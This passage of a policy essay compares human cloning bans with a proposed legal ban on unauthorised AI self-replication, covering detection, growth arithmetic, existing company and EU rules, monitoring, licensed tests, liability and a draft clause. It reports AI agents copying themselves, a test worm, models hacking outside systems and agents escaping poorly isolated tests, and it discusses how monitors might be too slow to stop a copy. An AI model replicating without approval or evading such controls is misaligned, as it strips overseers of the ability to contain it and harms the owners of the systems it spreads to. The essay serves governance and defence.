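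**Visibility.** Scher is optimistic about finding large data centres. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium or large town. Scher also suggests about three factories make the essential part of nearly all advanced AI chips. Human cloning is harder to monitor because a clinic can hide a cloned embryo among ordinary ones.

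An inspector who counted every large cluster could still miss the small installation on which a replicator started. Scher describes a draft limit of eight H100 chips, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000 and which few individuals would own. The worm tested by Guan and colleagues needed only one data-centre chip to run its model. A replicator's later spread might be easier to see, but by then someone would already have broken the ban.

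**Skill and equipment.** Cloning a second child takes almost everything the first did, including more eggs and more surrogates. A team that cloned one child would therefore remain a small danger unless it kept recruiting patients. With AI, most of the work goes into building the first replicator, and if someone publishes it, people with much less skill can release it again.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that once a powerful model's weights are public, it is very difficult to stop people from using them. The paper mentions autonomous replication as a capability that could trigger a halt in development. For open-weight models, that trigger could come too late, because people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. Regulators can close a fertility clinic and secure its embryos, but they cannot recall a file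 from every computer that holds it.

**Revulsion.** Most people find the idea of cloning a child repugnant, which affects the doctors, patients and investors a cloner would need. Scher points out that people do not yet universally regard AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Running many copies of a model is also normal in services people use every day. But unauthorised replication resembles a computer worm, and most people already think releasing a worm is wrong. A rule against unauthorised replication could therefore build on existing attitudes, while a rule against powerful AI would first have to change them. Grace suggests changing them by demonstrating the risk convincingly and stigmatising dangerous work.

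A cloned embryo cannot transfer itself to a womb or make another embryo, so every breach of a cloning ban involves people whom the law can deter or punish. Once a replicating AI system has started to spread, it can copy itself without a person deciding on each copy. It might find new machines faster than investigators could find the person who released it, and arresting that person would not stop it.

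A ban on AI self-replication has one partial advantage over a cloning ban, which is that developers can try to train an AI system to refuse to replicate without permission. But the models in the replication tests replicated when researchers told them to, so developers cannot yet rely on refusal. Someone who has a model's weights may also be able to train the refusal out of it.

### One breach and a million copies

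The last difference affects how many failures a ban can tolerate. Suppose someone releases a single replicator, every copy makes one more every three days, and none is removed. There would be two copies after three days, 1,024 after 30 days and 1,048,576 after 60 days.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. In a seven-day test, the worm built by Guan and colleagues spread faster than this, but on a small network of deliberately weak, undefended machines. On real networks, a replicator would also run out of suitable machines, and its growth would slow.

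Suppose 1,000 people are willing to break a ban. For simplicity, assume each person the ban fails to stop produces either one cloned child or one replicator that spreads as described above.

| Share of people stopped | Cloned children | AI copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | About 105 million |
| 99% | 10 | About 10 million |
| 99.9% | 1 | About 1 million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A cloning ban that stopped 99% of these people would be a great success. There would be ten cloned children, who would need care and legal protection, and the number would not grow by itself. A ban on AI replication with the same success rate would leave millions of copies. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% would cut the number of copies tenfold, but ten days of growth would cancel that reduction. The ban would have to stop about 99.93% of the people willing to attempt a release to have even a 50% chance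 of preventing every release, and about 99.995% to have a 95% chance.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues for strict monitoring and enforcement because one reckless country could build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Barnett thinks that keeping failures that rare for decades would probably require a global police state. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a worldwide pause even if governments could achieve one, because a global government strong enough to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely. Cloning bans never raised this problem, since governments could accept an occasional failure.

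But the example depends heavily on nobody removing any copies. If defenders deleted 40% of all copies every three days, just after each doubling, the number would grow by a factor of only 1.2 each time, and one replicator would lead to about 38 copies after 60 days, not a million. If they deleted more than half, the population would shrink. A ban on replication could therefore tolerate some breaches if defenders responded quickly, though this calculation would no longer hold if a copy learned to evade them. A ban on superintelligence leaves less room to recover from a breach, because defenders might not get a second chance against a system that could outwit everyone.

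### The argument from He Jiankui's breach

Opponents of bans can point to heritable genome editing instead of cloning. He Jiankui broke the rule against it, so they may say that bans on technology are useless and that a ban on AI replication would be too. Alvy (2026) comes close to this view in *Diez tecnologías en las que la humanidad se autolimita*, a Spanish blog post prompted by the debate about limits on AI. Alvy lists ten technologies that humanity restricts and remarks that someone willing to ignore the restrictions always turns up. Grace mentions He Jiankui's experiment as a minor exception and notes that he went to prison.

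The first weakness in the argument is that China's 2003 guidelines were not binding and carried no specific penalty, so the case is weak evidence about a criminal ban. A defender could answer that He Jiankui took the rules seriously enough to forge an ethics certificate, and a harsher law might only have made him hide the work better. This is possible, but Denis Rebrikov, who also wanted to edit embryos, sought permission and did not go ahead without it.

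The breach is much better established than any claim to have cloned a person, since a court accepted that three edited children had been born. But one breach does not show that a rule is useless. Laws against theft prevent some thefts even though people break them every day. To judge how well the rule worked, we would need to know how many edited children would have been born without any rule, and nobody knows that. Greely estimates that hundreds or even thousands of scientists had the ability to produce edited children, and only one team has verifiably done so. Others may have done so secretly, since a small edit is hard to recognise, but that is speculation.

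The argument is stronger for AI than for embryos. The edited children can't pass on the change until they have children of their own, perhaps 25 years later, while the replicator in the example doubles every three days. The experiment became public more than 17 months after the first meeting with the couples, and by then it had led to only two pregnancies. If a replicator went unnoticed for even two months, defenders might face a million copies. One breach among hundreds of capable people, which is a good record for embryos, could therefore be disastrous for AI.

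Even so, a ban on AI replication could be useful. Defenders who could contain ten outbreaks a year might be overwhelmed by a thousand, so a law that deterred most of the people willing to cause them could make a large difference.

He Jiankui's method of evading the rules is more worrying for AI than the evasion itself. He deceived the doctors who transferred the gene-edited embryos, and someone who wanted to release a replicator could similarly lie to a cloud company about how they would use its servers. He was exposed because he wanted scientific credit, which a criminal using a replicator to steal money would not want.

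## How a prohibition on AI replication could be written and enforced

A ban on unauthorised AI replication could build on several laws and company policies that already cover parts of the problem. None of those described below forbids people outright from letting an AI system copy itself. Lessons from cloning bans may help fill some of the gaps, but others need a different solution, mainly because anyone can download an open-weight model.

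### Rules that already touch replication

The most specific rule is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must consider a model's ability to self-replicate when they look for serious risks. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage.

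This duty would miss some of the replication researchers have already seen. An open-weight model is not in secure storage, and an agent that installs another developer's public model takes nothing from secure storage. The European Commission also notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

American state laws deal with replication indirectly. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will allow only 72 hours for reporting, and a similar law will take effect in Illinois. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. The framework defines loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer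 or user", which would cover an unapproved copy on an outside server. The EU code lists self-replication among the causes of loss of control, but OpenAI's otherwise similar list omits it.

Federal AI policy is voluntary so far. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, that would let the government block dangerous models.

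Meanwhile, the leading companies have downgraded replication in their own policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024, the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but does not automatically trigger the safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed its next standard of protection. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version concerns replication.

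OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication from the capabilities the company tracks to those it only researches. To qualify for tracking, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself on it, but the company dropped that threshold in the next version.

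All three companies made these changes before the replication tests of 2026. Those tests weaken the claim that the ability to replicate can't be measured, but they do not show that replication alone would do harm on the scale OpenAI requires. A critic rejects that standard in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that it is hopeless to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail. OpenAI's definition also leaves out replication that uses abilities the company tracks separately, so an agent that broke into computers to copy itself might count only as a cybersecurity risk.

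Another weakness of voluntary policies is that, like China's 2003 guidelines on embryos, they are unenforceable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and safety experts thought the models might have crossed a line in OpenAI's own policy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI itself decides whether they did and what the consequences are. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

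A statute would let a court decide disputes over the prohibition. But Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and no legislature works that fast. A law could set out the prohibition and leave the technical tests to a regulator, much as the British Act of 2008 let ministers add permitted treatments.

### Replication alone or a broader ban

Every delegation at the UN talks on cloning wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but the talks failed because governments tried to settle research cloning in the same treaty. This is a reason to ban unauthorised AI replication first and leave recursive self-improvement and superintelligence to a later agreement.

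Replication is also easier to define than recursive self-improvement. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic revised its definition of a threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. In July it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One of its tests is whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress. OpenAI's framework asks whether AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. The two companies use different definitions even though each measures only its own research. Governments would find it harder to agree on one because they would have to inspect each other's companies.

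Supporters of a broader text can reply that a ban on replication would address the lesser danger. Three appeals from 2026 concern how fast AI improves rather than whether it copies itself. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports two from July. The Rome Declaration, from an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts, called for measures to prevent fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety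 Laws*).

A narrow ban would also leave models able to replicate. Companies could keep building models that were better at it, and containment could fail with each new one. A rule about copying would do almost nothing to stop a system that could outwit its developers. Governments that signed a narrow ban might lose interest in negotiating a more difficult agreement.

These are good reasons to want a second agreement, but weaker reasons to delay the first. At the UN, governments that regarded embryos as human beings believed that a narrow treaty would authorise killing them. People who want to stop superintelligence have no similar reason to think a ban on unauthorised replication is wrong in itself. Governments could easily address their fear that silence would look like permission by stating in the treaty that it does not authorise anything it leaves out. They could also add a protocol later,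 as the Council of Europe did in 1998 when it added a ban on cloning to its 1997 convention.

It is less clear where they would negotiate. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets next in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that. China is building a separate organisation, which 29 countries have agreed to establish.

### Forbidding the act when anyone can do it

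The British cloning law of 2001 prohibited one step, placing a cloned embryo in a woman, but let scientists learn how to make such embryos under licence. An equivalent AI law would forbid unapproved copying but let companies build models capable of it. This could work while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because inspectors would know where to find the developer and it would have a lot to lose, much like a licensed clinic.

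An open-weight model can replicate without any facility comparable to a cloning clinic. In Palisade's tests, a Qwen model that anyone can download copied itself to a vulnerable machine in a third of its attempts. A law could still make it a crime to release such a model as a worm, but authorities could usually prevent the crime only by acting earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights.

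Annas and colleagues suggested keeping people who had cloned embryos apart from people who had patients. A similar AI law could let developers train and study models that can replicate but forbid them to publish the weights. The law would then cover a class of systems much smaller than superintelligence, and it would restrict only publication.

Barnett and colleagues found that most plans for halting dangerous AI depend on limiting open release, and that governments face no technical obstacle to limiting it. The alternatives are far from ready, since nobody has a working prototype of a model that resists retraining for dangerous purposes or of one that runs only on approved hardware.

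The rule would need a test for deciding which weights developers may publish. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) recommends limits on training computation over tests of dangerous abilities, because tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. That objection is weaker here, since the test would look for a known ability, self-replication. Model size would be a poor substitute for a test. In Palisade's experiment, the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did better than an older one with 122 billion. A regulator could use training computation to decide which developers must run the test, and the test result to decide whether they may publish.

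Testers would have to give the model good software and several attempts, because Guan and colleagues found that the software around a small model can supply knowledge the model lacks. Even then, a model that passed the test might learn to replicate after somebody retrained it.

A publication rule would have drawbacks. University researchers, small companies and countries without large AI developers depend on open-weight models, and the rule would leave the most capable models to a few companies. It would not affect weights already in circulation. It would also need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models and people elsewhere could download them. These drawbacks are a reason to restrict only models that complete the whole replication sequence. The rule is still needed alongside the ban on copying, because that ban gives the authorities almost nothing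 to inspect once the weights are public.

### Who could notice a copy

Cloning laws rely on the fertility clinic to notice a forbidden embryo, and He Jiankui's team got past that control by deceiving the doctors. No single organisation is similarly placed to notice AI replication, so a law would have to divide that job among several.

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see | What they can do |
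|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Activity on its own servers | Use of weights that others have downloaded | Stop a run or close an account |
| Publisher of weights | The files on offer and the number of downloads | What people do with the files | Withhold or remove a model |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, which machines they use and how much data they move | Whether someone approved a copy | Shut down the machines |
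| Network operator | Large transfers between unusual places | The content of encrypted traffic | Block traffic or quarantine a device |

Developers are best placed to see what their models do, but even their monitoring has had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the company had not monitored every run, in training or otherwise, in which models could use tools. After the July hack of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Automatic detectors now examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

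That may be too slow to stop a copy. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection could transfer in just over seven minutes. Preventing the transfer requires an automatic barrier. OpenAI announced one in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the company now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects a model online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

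Such precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company could save that money by skipping monitoring, which is a reason to require it of all companies.

Cloud providers could check who their customers are, as banks do, and Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend such checks for buyers of computing power. A customer can lie about the purpose, as He Jiankui's team did, but the check would at least give investigators a name. Finding a replicator among lawful customers is harder. Barnett and colleagues consider controls on a whole data centre, such as switching off its chips, ready to use. They do not consider software for monitoring particular jobs ready, and people may be able to evade it. Customer checks would also miss a worm on hijacked computers, because it would not open an account.

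Closer inspection would mean reading the work of millions of innocent customers. A better rule would require cloud providers and network operators to act quickly when a developer or public authority tells them about a copy, and to report obvious signs of one that they notice. It would not require them to search everything.

### Licensed tests

Researchers have to let AI systems try to replicate to find out whether they can. Britain faced a comparable problem with research cloning and solved it with licences. He Jiankui's forged ethics certificate shows how approval can fail if no national body checks it. For replication tests, a national authority should issue the licences and keep a register that cloud providers can consult.

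The exemption should depend on how researchers run the test as well as why. The EU's AI Act illustrates the danger of considering only the purpose. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the tests during which the companies' agents hacked outside systems. If they are right, the Act does not apply to a test even after it has affected systems outside the laboratory.

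A licence could require researchers to use isolated machines, limit the number of copies and delete them when the test ends. Someone outside the research team should check the isolation before a test begins, because a misunderstanding with a partner left Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. If a copy escaped, anyone who had ignored these conditions would lose the protection of the exemption. A developer whose model replicated itself in a properly isolated test could not publish the weights but would face no penalty, since a penalty would give developers a reason to avoid testing.

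Outside observers could make the conditions credible. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four research organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure workplace, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A licensing authority could use a similar arrangement but should appoint the observers itself.

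Opponents of research cloning warned that if laboratories made many cloned embryos, someone would eventually implant one. Software that researchers write to make a model spread poses a comparable danger, so a licence should cover how they store it and whom they give it to. Complete secrecy would be a mistake because defenders need to study such software too, but researchers could share it with vetted security teams before publishing anything.

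Licensing would slow small university groups most. The authority could let them register standard tests instead of waiting for approval for each one. It should not exempt them just because their experiments are small, since the worm in Guan and colleagues' test needed only one data-centre chip to run its model.

### Liability when nobody ordered the copy

The doctors who transferred the embryos did not know that He Jiankui had edited them, and the court punished the three people who had arranged the deception. This supports holding people responsible for what they knew and controlled, not for performing the last step. Anyone who deliberately releases a replicator, or tricks a company into hosting one, should face criminal punishment.

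He's case is less helpful when an agent copies itself without anyone intending it. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. That would give developers a strong reason to take care, but it could be unfair to a developer whose model somebody else had modified and deployed without safeguards.

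Liability could instead fall on whoever controls the AI. A developer would be liable for a model on its own servers, and an operator for an agent it had set to work on rented machines. Each would have to pay for the damage unless it had taken the precautions the regulator required. A publisher that released weights in breach of the rule would share the liability. But an amateur who let a replicator loose could never pay for the damage it might do, which is another reason to control the publication of weights.

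### Reporting and the people who know

Speed matters more in reporting a replicator than in reporting an edited child. If the copies doubled every three days, as in the earlier example, there would be two by New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, about three by the EU code's five-day deadline, and 32 by California's 15-day deadline. It would be reasonable to require a first warning within 24 hours, with details to follow. Such a short deadline would produce false alarms, and companies might hide incidents that could lead to punishment. To discourage this, a court could impose a lower penalty on a company that reported promptly and helped remove the copies.

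Many people who knew of He's project kept quiet, perhaps because they were unsure of his intentions or did not know whom to tell. Anthropic's policy lets its staff report violations anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic (2026) has also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The EU code is weaker on this point and mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy company culture.

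Whistleblower rules that protect only employees would not have covered many of the people around He Jiankui, who included a consultant, foreign scientists and a former colleague. A law on AI replication should protect anyone who reports a reasonable suspicion and name an authority that accepts reports from abroad.

It is harder to say whether everyone who knows of a violation should be legally required to report it. Such a duty might have prompted a report from the geneticist who sat in on He Jiankui's first consent meeting and thought it was not his business. But a junior engineer could also be punished for misreading an ambiguous log, and trivial reports could overwhelm the authority. The duty should therefore apply only to companies, cloud providers and licensed testers, and the law should protect anyone else who chooses to report.

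### A draft clause

The following clause extends the earlier proposed rule against unapproved copies. Its "limits" would again specify where copies may run, how many may exist and who can shut them down.

> No one may let an AI system transfer its weights, or set up another system of similar or greater ability, except within limits that a responsible person and the hardware's controller have knowingly approved in advance. No one may publish the weights of a model that can replicate in the standard test. Licensed tests on isolated machines are exempt. Whoever controls a system must report any unapproved copy within 24 hours and help remove it. Deliberately breaking these rules is a crime. A controller who neglected required precautions must pay for the damage, even if nobody ordered the copy. No one may retaliate against a person who reports a suspected breach. Nothing here permits recursive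 self-improvement.

| Element | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Another system of similar or greater ability" | Agents have installed other developers' models, which a ban on exact copies would miss |
| "Knowingly approved" | He's team obtained the doctors' cooperation by deceiving them |
| Ban on publishing some weights | Anyone can run a published model, and nobody can recall it |
| Licensed tests on isolated machines | Britain licensed research cloning; agents have escaped from badly isolated tests |
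| Report within 24 hours | Copies can multiply before a slower deadline expires |
| Crime for deliberate breach | China's 2003 guidelines carried no specific penalty |
| Payment for neglected precautions | An agent may copy itself without any person intending it |
| Protection for anyone who reports | Many of those who knew of He's project did not work for him |
| No permission for self-improvement | At the UN, opponents of a narrow cloning ban feared that it would authorise whatever it left out |
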